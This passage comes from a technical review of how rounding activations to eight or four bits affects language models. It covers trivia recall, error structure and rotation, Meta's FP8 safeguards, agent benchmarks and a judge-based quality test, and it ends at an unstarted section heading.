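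Difficulty may be a proxy for two other factors, though. Harder problems take longer solutions, which give errors more time to build up. Models are also more often close to the line between solving and failing them, so a small disturbance can change the result. In one experiment, *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* varied the length of reasoning on the same problems. Models gained from being made to reason for longer, but quantized ones gained less than the originals, and the researchers suspect a buildup of errors. Only the weights were quantized in that experiment, so it doesn't show whether rounding activations has the same effect.

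Outside reasoning, a task's difficulty predicts little about how much quantization will harm it. Mekala and colleagues found that FP8 harmed the easiest of their three RULER tasks more than at least one of the harder ones. *UniComp* (2026), which compares several ways to compress models, reports that factual recall holds up best, while multi-step reasoning, other languages and instruction-following suffer more. But its conclusions don't separate the effects of rounding activations from those of rounding weights, so they can't be counted as evidence about activations.

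Input length predicts losses from quantization well for four-bit weights but poorly for FP8, which scores as well as the 16-bit model on ONERULER at 128,000 tokens. Language predicts losses only weakly at eight bits. It made no difference to FP8 on retrieval, and the two INT8 losses outside English appeared in different tests at different model sizes.

For eight-bit activations, then, none of the three helps much in predicting where losses will appear. The rounding method helps more. SmoothQuant recovered most of what the 103B Command model had lost on translated MMLU, but it caused the loss in the 1.5B reasoning model, where the other two methods avoided it. The FP8 loss on stories with many requirements is the only one here that nobody has yet removed with a better method, and nobody seems to have tried.

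## Controlled experiments with four-bit activations: what is lost and why

Tests of reasoning models at four bits usually quantized the weights and cache as well as the activations, so it is hard to say which caused the losses. In their main experiments, Sathyanarayanan and Xu left the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the activations to four bits (W16A4). The models lost a larger share of their right answers on trivia than on commonsense tests, and were most likely to lose facts that other models didn't know.

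Sathyanarayanan and Xu ran their main tests on four base models: Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. They rounded the input of every linear layer to INT4, with one scale per token. They normally rotated the activations first with QuaRot's Hadamard matrices, because four-bit rounding without rotation ruined the models. Llama's perplexity, for example, rose from 7.5 to 142. They simulated the rounding in 16-bit arithmetic, so their results don't show how four-bit activations affect speed.

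The researchers chose the clipping ratio that gave each model its lowest perplexity and called this the tuned setting. For comparison, they ran deliberately worse settings, such as no clipping, too much clipping, and six-bit activations without rotation.

### Trivia falls further than commonsense

TriviaQA and NQ-Open test closed-book question answering, in which the model gets no document to consult. Each had 1,000 questions, and an answer had to match an accepted one exactly. The commonsense score is the average of six standard tests, including ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande. The table shows each score at 16 bits and then with tuned four-bit activations.

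| Model | Perplexity | Commonsense | MMLU | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.81 → 8.36 | 68.1 → 66.1 | 56.5 → 53.6 | 56.2 → 50.3 | 21.5 → 18.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.73 → 9.27 | 70.1 → 68.0 | 53.1 → 49.8 | 53.4 → 45.9 | 18.0 → 16.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.39 → 10.86 | 64.0 → 60.4 | 62.7 → 57.5 | 35.5 → 29.6 | 14.4 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, full-width rotation | 7.90 → 8.67 | 69.9 → 67.4 | – | 47.3 → 41.1 | 22.4 → 17.3 |
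| Qwen3-4B, block rotation | 7.90 → 10.29 | 69.9 → 65.7 | 73.1 → 66.7 | 47.3 → 34.9 | 22.4 → 14.1 |

Llama's recovery is 97% on the commonsense tests, which many operators would accept, but below 90% on TriviaQA. Across the first four rows, perplexity rises by 6 to 16%, while closed-book accuracy falls by 10 to 23% of its original value.

Guessing accounts for part of the contrast between trivia and commonsense. Random answers would average about 29% across the six commonsense tests, because five are multiple choice, but would score almost nothing on TriviaQA. Llama lost 5% of its above-chance score on commonsense and 10% on TriviaQA.

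With the same correction, Llama's 2.9-point drop on MMLU is 9% of its score above guessing, nearly as large as its loss on TriviaQA. The corrected MMLU losses for Gemma and Qwen3-1.7B are 12% and 14%, against 14% and 17% on TriviaQA. In these three models, the loss did show up on a standard benchmark, but the raw score made it look smaller. The block-rotated Qwen3-4B, however, lost 13% of its corrected MMLU score and 26% on TriviaQA, perhaps because recognizing an answer among four is easier than producing it.

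Models were better at using facts supplied in a short text. On CoQA, where the answer is in a short passage, models with the tuned settings lost at most 6%. They lost 8 to 15% on six LongBench tests with documents of up to 8,000 tokens.

A percentage rise in perplexity and a percentage fall in accuracy are in different units, which complicates the claim in the paper's title that perplexity understates what rounding removes. Llama's 7% rise in perplexity, for instance, is only a 3% rise in average log loss, the quantity that training minimizes. There's no obvious reason for either percentage to match the drop in TriviaQA accuracy.

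Perplexity did rank the settings well. In 33 of 34 pairs of settings for the same model, the one with the larger rise in perplexity also had the larger closed-book loss. But many of these pairs were easy to rank because one of the two settings was deliberately bad. Nikolić and colleagues found that perplexity stopped predicting benchmark scores among weight-only versions close to the original, and the same could be true of well-made four-bit activations.

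Choosing settings by perplexity can also harm an ability that perplexity barely reflects. Sathyanarayanan and Xu trained the rotation of most inputs in Qwen3-4B to improve its predictions of running text. Perplexity fell from 10.29 to 9.73 and TriviaQA accuracy rose by 2.6 points, but accuracy at finding one of 16 random key-value pairs in the prompt fell by 6.2 points.

### Facts that other models don't know

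On the 2,000 closed-book questions, each model's best four-bit setting made 139 to 164 right answers wrong and corrected 44 to 58 wrong ones, whereas the flips in the eight-bit Llama models nearly balanced. Even if a model had the fewest losses and the most gains in these ranges, its net loss would be more than five standard errors.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu conclude that rounding removes knowledge rather than just making answers noisier. The imbalance alone can't establish this, because a trivia question has countless wrong answers and a random disturbance will rarely produce the right one. "Removes" is also too strong in one sense. The weights are unchanged in these runs, so the rounded model still stores the facts but has lost the ability to retrieve them, and turning off the rounding would bring the answers back.

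Two settings of the same model had 1.1 to 2.6 times as many lost questions in common as they would have if their losses were independent. So some answers are more easily lost than others, whichever setting is used.

To find out which answers are lost, Sathyanarayanan and Xu counted how many of the other three unrounded models could answer each question. At its best four-bit setting, each model lost 43 to 51% of its answers to questions that no other model could answer. On questions that all the others could answer, three of the models lost only 6 to 9% of their answers, while Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model on these questions, lost 19%. Qwen3-1.7B's 43% figure is based on just 18 questions.

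This count is a rough stand-in for rarity. It measures how widely a fact is known among four small models, which probably depends on how often the fact appears in training text, but nobody measured that directly.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested a simpler explanation, that the unrounded models had already given those answers low probability. They sorted the questions into four groups by the probability each unrounded model gave to the correct answer, then compared losses within each group. The models still lost 38 to 56% of the answers that no other model got right, compared with 9 to 12% of those that all three got right.

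They also fitted a statistical model that used both measures to predict whether an answer would be lost. Each additional language model that knew the answer multiplied the odds of loss by 0.46. Three would multiply the odds by about 0.1, turning a 50% chance of loss into 9%. Once the statistical model included this count, confidence added almost nothing to the prediction.

The check makes the simpler explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Confidence in the correct answer is a poor guide to the strength of the next-best answer, and a model can switch to another answer even when the correct one had a fairly high probability. Repeating the 16-bit test with different example questions in the prompt would show how many of the fragile answers change without any rounding.

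### Deleting a signal and adding noise

If rounding errors acted like random noise, the damage would depend only on their size. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested this by replacing the real errors with two substitutes. One is Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with the same average power. The other keeps the size of every error but randomizes its sign.

The signs of the errors matter because the deadzone rounds small activations to zero, so their errors can add up instead of canceling. Suppose 100 activations are all 0.3 and the step is 1. They all round to zero, so if the next layer adds them up, it gets 0 instead of 30. If each error were still 0.3 in size but had a random sign, each activation would become either 0 or 0.6. The errors would mostly cancel, and the sum would typically be within about 3 of 30.

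Sathyanarayanan and Xu first tried this on the hidden state after a single block, without rotation. They measured induction, the ability to copy whatever followed the current token when it last appeared in a random sequence. The figures are the median share of induction accuracy retained across four models.

| Change to the hidden state | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | 100% | 68% | 0.1% |
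| Gaussian noise of the same size | 100% | 94% | 68% |
| Real error with random signs | 100% | 94% | 70% |

At three bits, the real quantization error destroyed the ability, but errors of the same size with random signs left most of it intact. At eight bits, none of these errors caused damage.

They then returned to rounding the input of every linear layer and split the error into parts, including the deletion of values in the deadzone and the ordinary rounding of larger values. The next table shows the damage to induction from each part alone, and from Gaussian noise, as a percentage of the damage from the full error. The parts' percentages needn't add up to 100% because their effects interact.

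| Model | Activations | Deadzone | Ordinary rounding | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | INT6, no rotation | 66% | 27% | 54% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | INT6, no rotation | 53% | 27% | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | INT4, rotated | 15% | 72% | 101% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | INT4, rotated | 11% | 71% | 121% |
| Qwen3-4B | INT4, block-rotated | 28% | 63% | 108% |
| Qwen3-8B | INT4, rotated | 8% | 71% | 116% |
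| Gemma-2-2B | INT4, rotated | 18% | 60% | 81% |

Without rotation, deletion causes most of the damage to induction, and noise of the same size does only about half as much harm. After rotation, ordinary rounding causes most of the damage, and noise approximates its effect fairly well.

#### What the crest factor shows

The crest factor, which is the largest activation divided by the root-mean-square of the activations, explains the change. Without rotation, the average crest factor ranged from 7.5 to 47, depending on the model and the type of layer. Full rotation lowered the average to between 3.5 and 3.9, about what is expected for normally distributed random numbers.

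The formula for integer rounding error, $\kappa/(q\sqrt{12})$, gives 14 to 16% for these lower crest factors at four bits. Squared, this is 2.1 to 2.6% of the activations' power, which is what Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured.

The formula fails without rotation. The worst input in Llama-3.2-3B has a crest factor of 27, for which the formula predicts an error larger than the activations, but the measured error has 38% of the activations' power. The formula overestimates the error because a value that rounds to zero can't be wrong by more than its own size, and at this crest factor nearly every value rounds to zero.

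The input to the down-projection, the last linear layer in each block, had the largest outliers in every model tested. Without rotation, four-bit quantization rounded 93 to 98% of this input's values to zero, removing 19 to 31% of its power. With full rotation, it rounded 19 to 22% of the values to zero, removing only 0.5% of the power.

Stochastic rounding provides another test of whether the size of the error matters most after rotation. It rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average error zero, so 0.3 becomes 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise. This stops the deadzone from systematically deleting small values but doubles the error power, or mean-square error. For a value a fraction $f$ of the way between two steps, the error power is $f(1-f)\Delta^2$, which averages $\Delta^2/6$ over all fractions, against $\Delta^2/12$ for ordinary rounding. In Qwen3-1.7B,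 stochastic rounding increased the TriviaQA loss from 10.7 points to 22.5, roughly in proportion to the error power, so removing the systematic error didn't help.

#### Where the account fails

Results on closed-book questions don't fit the idea that rotated error is just noise. Llama-3.2-3B lost 227 of its 777 right answers when its activations were rotated and rounded to four bits without clipping. It lost 242 with random-sign errors, which is not significantly different, and 506 with Gaussian noise, more than twice as many.

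Perplexity was almost the same with the real rounding error (8.84) as with Gaussian noise (8.94). This result is the paper's best evidence that perplexity can understate a loss of factual recall, because it doesn't depend on comparing measures with different units. It comes from artificial noise, though, and in Qwen3-1.7B the difference in lost answers was small, with 247 lost to noise and 211 to rounding.

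Since random signs made little difference, Sathyanarayanan and Xu conclude that what matters here is how error sizes are spread across channels. How they matched the noise could also contribute. They describe the noise as having the same power per token in one place and per channel in another. If they matched it per channel, tokens with small activations would have received more noise than rounding gives them.

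The account also fits retrieval less well than induction. After full rotation in Llama and Gemma, Gaussian noise damaged retrieval from 16 key-value pairs only about 60% as much as the real quantization error did, so some harmful structure in the error survives rotation.

The crest factor also does not predict which models deletion harms most. Sathyanarayanan and Xu compared unrotated six-bit activations with rotated four-bit activations at similar perplexity. In Qwen3-1.7B, the unrotated version lost 11.3 points more on TriviaQA than the rotated version, although its perplexity was only slightly higher. The other three models showed no clear gap. Yet four-bit rounding deletes the least power from the down-projection input in Qwen3-1.7B and the most in Llama.

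Targeted repairs suggest that the damage to stored facts is separate from the damage to retrieval from the prompt. Restoring 30 attention heads to their original outputs recovered 59 to 74% of the retrieval loss in three models, measured by the probability of the correct answer. Keeping the same number of heads at eight bits made no detectable difference to scores on TriviaQA or NQ-Open.

### A layer width that QuaRot can't rotate

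The two rows for Qwen3-4B in the first table differ because of the width of one of the model's inputs. QuaRot's software builds a Hadamard matrix by combining a small stored matrix with powers of two, but it has no stored matrix that fits the down-projection input's 9,728 channels (19 × 512). An easy workaround is to divide the channels into 19 blocks of 512 and rotate each block separately.

A block rotation spreads an outlier only within its own block. With blocks of 512 channels, an activation of 60 adds or subtracts about 2.7 in each channel of its block. Rotating all 9,728 channels together would reduce that to 0.6. The block-rotated input had a crest factor of 7.0, and its rounding error had 8.0% of the activations' power, compared with 2.1 to 2.6% for fully rotated inputs.

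Sathyanarayanan and Xu found a way to rotate all 9,728 channels together. Since 9,728 is 76 × 128, the software can arrange the activations in a grid of 76 rows and 128 columns, then mix them along both directions with Hadamard matrices of those sizes. Every activation then affects every channel. The crest factor fell to 3.85 and the error power to 2.5%.

Averaged over three random versions of the rotation, the TriviaQA loss fell from 11.2 points to 6.0. The improvements in the three versions were 6.2, 4.4 and 4.9 points, each clearly above zero. The NQ-Open loss fell from 7.2 points to 5.6, which was significant when the three versions were combined but in only one version on its own. The full-width rotation took about as long as the block rotation for 2,048 tokens (0.38 versus 0.40 milliseconds) but longer for a single token (0.09 versus 0.06), though the code wasn't optimized for speed.

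Ten of the 42 popular open models that Sathyanarayanan and Xu checked have at least one width that QuaRot can't rotate whole. Most of them probably have less to gain from full rotation than Qwen3-4B, whose block-rotated input had the highest crest factor of the seven they measured. In Qwen2.5-7B, the next highest, full rotation reduced the TriviaQA loss from 3.8 points to 1.8. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, where block rotation had already reduced the crest factor to 4.1, full rotation made no detectable difference.

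The result may not carry over to NVFP4, where only 16 values share a scale. In tests by Egiazarian and colleagues, rotation slightly lowered NVFP4's recovery with plain rounding. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) reports that the average effect of rotation on NVFP4 is small or negative, regardless of the rotation's size.

### Adding four-bit weights

A model with four-bit weights and activations (W4A4) loses more facts than one with four-bit activations alone. Sathyanarayanan and Xu added INT4 weights, adjusted with GPTQ, to the tuned settings. The table gives the TriviaQA loss in points.

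| Model | W16A4 | W4A4 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.9 | 13.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, full-width rotation | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, block rotation | 12.4 | 13.3 |

Rounding the activations alone caused most of the W4A4 loss in every model except Llama, where more than half of the loss appeared only after the weights were rounded too. The exact shares are uncertain because the results come from one rotation seed and 1,000 questions.

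*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, makes the opposite comparison at a much larger scale. It keeps the same NVFP4 weights in the experts of a 375-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model and changes only their activations. Compared with BF16, the average over three benchmarks changed by −0.74 points with four-bit activations, −0.07 with eight-bit and +0.75 with 16-bit. The report plausibly attributes the loss to four-bit activations, but the gain at 16 bits is just as large and unexplained, so chance may account for much of the difference. The scores were also around 95%, which leaves little room to see a change.

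### Other evidence on rare facts

No independent group appears to have repeated the closed-book experiment, and no one seems to have run a comparable test of FP4 on a finished model. Egiazarian and colleagues tested FP4 on four benchmarks, which include MMLU but no closed-book questions with free-form answers.

The closest FP4 evidence concerns training. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small models (up to 97 million weights) from scratch on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how often each fact appeared. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. Some models used simulated NVFP4 arithmetic throughout training, and others used BF16.

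When trained on biographies alone, the NVFP4 models needed 1.32 times as many exposures to recall a fact, although their average loss was only 0.5% higher. When the biographies were mixed into web text, the models needed 1.52 times as many exposures and their loss was 2% higher.

Most of this effect came from slower learning. The NVFP4-trained models still needed 1.26 and 1.30 times as many exposures when Lu and Zhang tested them with BF16 arithmetic. On a logarithmic scale, rounding during the test therefore accounted for about 15% of the effect with biographies alone and 37% with web text. This part is the most relevant to activation quantization, but it also includes weight rounding, and these models had adapted to rounding during training. For FP8 training, the multiplier was 1.11, barely distinguishable from 1.

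The experiment also shows how an average can hide worse performance on rare facts. Equal numbers of people appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times, so half of all the biographies were about the most frequent group. Both kinds of model had learned the facts about that group. For facts seen one to four times, NVFP4 raised the loss on the words that state the fact by 0.67 to 0.85 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of log loss. The average rise was 0.32 nats when every fact counted equally, but only 0.04 when facts were weighted by how often they appeared, as they are in ordinary validation text.

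*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports a parallel result for weight-only quantization. After very aggressive rounding, usually to about two bits per weight, some small models could still use rare words in a text but could no longer define them. Others, such as Qwen2.5-3B, lost both abilities completely. The study did not quantize activations, and two-bit weights are far coarser than anything in a normal W4A4 model.

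#### Why biographies seem to show the opposite

The biography test by Mekala and colleagues appears to contradict the finding about rare facts. Four-bit models lost the most, up to 3.7 points, on people who appear very often in Wikipedia, and less on obscure people. Mekala and colleagues suggest that scores for obscure people were already too low to fall much further.

Such a floor effect could reconcile the two studies because Mekala and colleagues report the drop in points, whereas Sathyanarayanan and Xu report the share of correct answers lost. Suppose a model's score falls from 60 to 57 on famous people and from 10 to 8 on obscure ones. The drop in points is larger for famous people (3 versus 2), but the share lost is larger for obscure people (20% versus 5%). Checking whether this happened would require the original scores for each group.

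Refusals may matter as well. Mekala and colleagues found that most of the four-bit decline came from replies with no checkable claims, which score zero. Llama-3.1-70B gave such replies for 29% of people at 16 bits and for 52% in its worst four-bit version. A refusal lowers the score most when the model would otherwise have written an accurate biography, and accurate biographies are usually of famous people. The model can also choose which facts to mention in a biography, whereas a trivia question requires a particular one.

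All the four-bit versions in that study were weight-only, so it can't show whether four-bit activations cause a loss of rare facts.

### From four bits to eight

To test whether eight-bit error acts like noise, Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the hidden state after one block in 12 models without rotation. With one scale per token, the real error and Gaussian noise of the same size gave practically the same perplexity in the median case. At four bits, perplexity was 2.25 times as high with the real error as with the noise. With one scale for the whole matrix, it was 31 times as high even at eight bits, partly because of the massive activation at the first token. The researchers didn't test eight-bit activations on closed-book questions.

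Their six-bit results give a rough estimate of the loss at INT8. With six-bit activations and no rotation, the four models lost 11.2 to 23.0 points on TriviaQA. An INT8 step is 31/127 as large as an INT6 step, so the error power is about 17 times smaller. If the loss is proportional to error power, plain INT8 with per-token scales would lower these models' scores by 0.7 to 1.4 points. The true loss is probably smaller, because the six-bit error includes damage from deletion that largely disappears at eight bits. SmoothQuant or rotation would reduce it further.

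In one of Sathyanarayanan and Xu's eight-bit tests, a SmoothQuant W8A8 version of Qwen3-8B had 11% higher perplexity than the original, although its induction and retrieval scores didn't fall. They didn't test this version on closed-book questions. *Sable* reports a perplexity rise of only 1.7% for INT8 on Qwen3-32B, so the quantization recipe may have caused the larger rise.

The estimate comes from base models with at most four billion weights, and larger models may retrieve facts more robustly. It doesn't apply to FP8, whose errors are distributed differently. A direct test would take little compute. If about 2% of answers flip, as in Dutta and colleagues' trivia results for LLM.int8(), a paired comparison on 2,000 questions could detect a one-point loss.

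## Behaviour in use: served models, agent runs and third-party hosts

Meta found a fault in its own FP8 model that benchmarks had missed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the FP8 version of Meta's 405B model often scored about the same as the BF16 version on standard benchmarks, even without special precautions, but occasionally produced corrupted responses. These failures were too rare to change the average score. Meta gives no rate or example, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problem was.

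### How a date can corrupt a reply

At 16 bits, the model doesn't fit in the memory of one machine with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, so Meta spread it over two machines. FP8 made prompt processing up to 50% faster. Meta rounded most of the weights and activations in the feedforward layers to FP8. These layers process each token separately and take about half of the computing time. Meta kept the attention layers at 16 bits, so it quantized less of the model than Kurtić and colleagues did in their W8A8 version, which used FP8 in every linear layer inside the blocks.

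Meta traces the problem to tokens that are hard to predict, such as dates. These tokens can produce very large activations, which need a large scale to fit within FP8's range. Many small activations then underflow, falling to zero or into the range where FP8 has few values.

FP8 has such a wide range that it takes an extreme outlier to cause large errors in small activations. Suppose a token's largest activation is 12,000. The scale is 12,000/448, or 26.8, and every activation below 0.026 in magnitude becomes zero. Those between 0.026 and 0.42 are rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.0523, so an activation of 0.08 becomes 0.105, an error of 31%.

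Meta added three safeguards. The first is an upper limit of 1,200 on the dynamic scaling factor. Meta doesn't define that factor, but it is probably the largest activation the scale has to cover, because a limit of 1,200 on the scale itself, as defined here, would only affect activations above 537,600. If so, the software clips the 12,000 to 1,200 and the scale falls to 2.7. The 0.08 then becomes 0.078, an error of 2%. Clipping therefore causes one large error but avoids many smaller ones. It may not be safe, because models depend on their outliers, but a clipped outlier is still far larger than the activations around it.

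Meta also gave each token its own activation scale and found that this worked better than one scale per matrix. It left the first and last layers at 16 bits but doesn't report how much this helped. Meta links the corrupted responses specifically to runs without the upper limit.

In their FP8 recipe for the same model, Kurtić and colleagues describe per-token scales but no upper limit on those scales. Their benchmark scores can't show whether their FP8 version occasionally fails in the same way.

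### Scoring 100,000 replies

Meta concluded that benchmarks "do not adequately reflect the effects of FP8 quantization" and replaced them with a larger test. It generated 100,000 responses with both the BF16 and the FP8 version and scored them with a reward model, which is trained to rate replies roughly as people would. With all three safeguards, the FP8 version had nearly the same distribution of scores as the BF16 version.

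The main strength of this test is its large number of replies. If one reply in 2,000 were corrupted, 100,000 replies would include about 50 corrupted ones. But those 50 would hardly change the shape of the score distribution, so someone would have to examine the lowest scores to find them.

Meta published the score distribution only for the version with safeguards, not for the version that produced corrupted responses, so outsiders can't tell whether the test would have caught the fault that prompted it. Comparing whole distributions also lets gains on some prompts cancel losses on others, as total benchmark scores do. Comparing the two scores for each prompt would avoid this.

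### Agents with FP8 models

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a database or a Python interpreter and reading the results. One changed decision can alter the steps that follow, so agents should be sensitive to small errors.

Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested models on routine office work with files, spreadsheets and databases. Each run of the benchmark, KAMI, generates 30 random versions of each of 19 kinds of task. Most models had eight runs, for a total of 4,560 attempts per model. The table gives the share of tasks completed by the five models that Roig tested both at full precision and in FP8, all on AMD's MI300X chips.

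| Model | Full precision | FP8 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | 88.2% | 88.8% | +0.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.6% | 73.1% | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.6% | 74.5% | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.6% | 63.7% | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.7% | 60.0% | +1.3 |

The gains of the last three models are about four to five standard errors, and Maverick's loss is a little over two, based on the variation between runs. But that variation doesn't include differences in hardware or software. Qwen3-32B at full precision scored 59.7% on Intel's Gaudi 3 chips, 1.9 points less than on AMD's, so changing chips affected the score about as much as FP8 did. Roig also used different versions of vLLM for different models. We can't conclude from these results that FP8 makes models better agents.

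The 235B model's total barely changed, but its scores on some single tasks changed a lot. One task asks for the words at two given positions in a long text. The full-precision version got it right 57.9% of the time and the FP8 version 40.0%. Both were right about 98% of the time when they used Python, but the full-precision version used it in 59% of attempts and the FP8 version in 41%. In the other attempts, the model often tried to count the words without running code, which never worked. Roig found that the model sometimes treated the message "Code executed successfully with no output" as a sign that Python was broken.

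On a database task with hints, FP8 did better, succeeding in 172 of 240 attempts, against 135 and 141 in two full-precision tests. Both changes are at least three standard errors, but they stood out among 19 tasks, so chance could have enlarged them. They suggest that an FP8 model can keep its overall score while becoming much worse at one task, because it uses a different method.

FP8 can also change how many tokens a model writes for a task. The FP8 version of Llama 3.3, which also had an eight-bit KV cache, wrote 21% more tokens per conversation.

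These models may not all have run at W8A8. Roig identifies them by checkpoint, the published file of weights and settings, but the checkpoint alone doesn't determine the activation format. The activations were probably in FP8 too, since MI300X chips can multiply FP8 numbers directly.

### Stable scores, more failed tool calls

In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested FP8 checkpoints that call for rounding each token's activations while the model runs. But they ran them on NVIDIA A100 chips, which have no FP8 arithmetic, so vLLM kept the activations at 16 bits. Their "FP8" results are therefore W8A16, and their "INT4" results are W4A16. These results are evidence about how agent benchmarks can hide damage, but not about activation quantization.

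In the benchmark, τ²-bench, an agent has to solve customers' problems for a shop or a telephone company, while another language model plays the customer. Jang and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and setting: four Gemma and Qwen models in both settings, and two more Qwen models in the telephone setting only. Each model attempted 114 tasks four times at each precision. The simulated customer always ran at 16 bits, so only the agent's precision changed.

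At four bits, no combination had a statistically significant change in score after correction for multiple comparisons. Tool use changed most for Gemma-4-31B in the telephone setting, where the agent often called tools it didn't have.

| Gemma-4-31B, telephone tasks | BF16 | FP8 W8A16 | INT4 W4A16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 66.7% | 70.2% | 65.4% |
| Calls to tools it didn't have | 649 | 554 | 1,646 |
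| Share of all its tool calls | 19.5% | 17.0% | 38.3% |

Nearly all of the wrongly called tools were real tools on the customer's phone, such as a speed test. The agent should have asked the customer to run them but tried to run them itself. The four-bit version made the same mistakes as the BF16 original, but more often. Only three of its 1,646 wrong calls named a tool that the original had never wrongly called.

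The score barely moved because the benchmark ends an attempt only after ten failed calls. The four-bit agent averaged 3.64 failed calls per attempt, compared with 1.45 for the BF16 agent, but both completed the task in 55% of the attempts that contained a failed call. The four-bit agent reached ten failed calls in 46 of 456 attempts, compared with five for the BF16 agent. The four-bit agent would have failed some of those 46 attempts anyway.

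Jang and colleagues rescored the finished attempts under a stricter rule, counting any attempt with more than a given number of failed calls as a failure. The four-bit agent trailed by 1.3 points with ten failed calls allowed, 7.5 points with five and 16.7 points with two. In the other nine combinations, the gap grew by at most 0.2 points.

This is a recalculation, and nobody has rerun the agents under the stricter limits. It also rests on one combination with a large increase in errors. Still, it is relevant to anyone whose agent can't safely retry, for instance because it sends payments.

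#### Would activation rounding do the same?

Jang and colleagues explain the pattern by how narrow each choice was, much as Dutta and colleagues explain flips. Rounding adds an error $\eta$ to the margin between the correct next token and the most likely wrong one, and a small error can reverse only a narrow choice. Rounding should therefore cause mistakes that the model was already close to making. In line with this, Qwen-3.6-27B called a missing tool only nine times at BF16 and hardly more often at four bits.

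This explains why the mistakes are familiar, but not why they more than doubled. If $\eta$ is as often positive as negative, it should also correct choices where the wrong token was slightly ahead. A large net increase requires either that the right token was narrowly ahead much more often than the wrong one, or that $\eta$ consistently favours the wrong tool. The share of wrong calls rose by about 17.6 points regardless of how often the BF16 agent had made them on a task, which fits the second explanation better.

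A consistent shift in behaviour is easier to explain by rounded weights than by rounded activations, because weight errors are the same every time. Activation errors change with every token and may cancel more often, although the deadzone can make them systematic too. Jang and colleagues list FP8 with rounded activations among the settings still to test. Their own eight-bit runs rounded only the weights (W8A16), and neither scores nor wrong calls got significantly worse in any combination.

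They also tried having the software reject each invalid call and ask the agent for a corrected one, up to three times. Wrong calls by the four-bit agent fell from 1,646 to 82, and its score rose to 71.3%, above the 68.9% of the BF16 agent with the same help. An operator can find this kind of failure by counting failed calls, which the benchmark's logs already record, and can fix it with retries like these.

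### Testing whether written answers are equally good

Many uses of language models have no tool calls to count and no single right answer. For these, researchers often ask another language model to rate the replies, but the ratings vary even when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, set out to measure that variation first. The study quantizes only weights, so only its method carries over to activation quantization.

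Kaplan ran the 16-bit model twice on each of 220 prompts and each altered version once. The prompts covered English and Chinese prose, short programs, arithmetic and harder problems. Claude Sonnet 5 rated every reply from 1 to 7 without knowing which version wrote it. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the ratings of the two 16-bit replies to prompt $i$, and $q_i$ is the rating of the quantized model's reply, the difference for that prompt is

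$$d_i = q_i - \frac{a_i + b_i}{2}.$$

The two 16-bit replies come from the same model, so their average difference should be zero, and a larger difference than chance would explain would reveal a fault in the test. Kaplan added a second check with speculative decoding, in which a faster model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them. Under the strict acceptance rule, the output has the same probabilities as the full model's, apart from tiny differences in arithmetic. This check exposed two programming errors while Kaplan was developing the test.

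A test must also be able to detect real damage. Kaplan therefore included versions of Qwen2.5-7B that skip nearly half of the model's layers and that earlier experiments had found to be worse. The judge rated them 1.07 and 1.67 points lower. Meta's published comparison of reward scores has no such check.

The next table gives the average differences with 95% intervals.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
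|---|---|---|
| Second 16-bit reply against the first | −0.05 (−0.18 to 0.08) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.25) |
| Strict speculative decoding | +0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) | −0.14 (−0.27 to −0.01) |
| Four-bit NF4, W4A16 | +0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) | −0.10 (−0.24 to 0.04) |
| Three-bit HQQ, W3A16 | −0.70 (−0.85 to −0.55) | −1.84 (−2.08 to −1.60) |

Kaplan decided beforehand that differences under 0.3 points wouldn't matter, and called a version equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for its mean difference lay between −0.3 and 0.3. For the four-bit Qwen model, the differences had a standard deviation of 0.84, so the standard error was $0.84/\sqrt{220}$, or 0.057, and the interval ran from about −0.08 to 0.10. The four-bit versions of both models passed, and the three-bit versions were clearly worse.

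Equivalence over all prompts doesn't guarantee equivalence on each kind of prompt. Kaplan's abstract describes the four-bit Qwen model as indistinguishable from the original on Chinese to within 0.3 points. But with only 40 Chinese prompts, the 90% interval extends down to about −0.38, outside that margin. The test found no significant loss on Chinese but didn't establish equivalence, and Kaplan leaves the result undecided in the paper's own table.

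The judge's inconsistency when rating the same reply twice accounted for only 8 to 12% of the variance in a comparison. Most of the rest came from the models writing different replies, so adding prompts would help more than improving the judge. Narrowing the 95% interval from ±0.11 to ±0.05 would take about 1,100 prompts.

Applied to W8A8 models, this test could set an upper bound on the average loss of quality in written answers, which Kurtić and colleagues' Arena-Hard scores and text-similarity measures don't provide. It wouldn't detect Meta's corrupted responses, because if one reply in 2,000 fell from a rating of 7 to 1, the average would fall by only 0.003 points.

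Measuring perplexity would not reliably catch these rare failures either. One looping reply from a model version that skipped layers had a perplexity of 1.15, lower than the normal reply's 1.24, because repeated text is easy to predict. Operators would do better to search many replies for repetition, text in the wrong script or missing endings.

### The same model from different hosts

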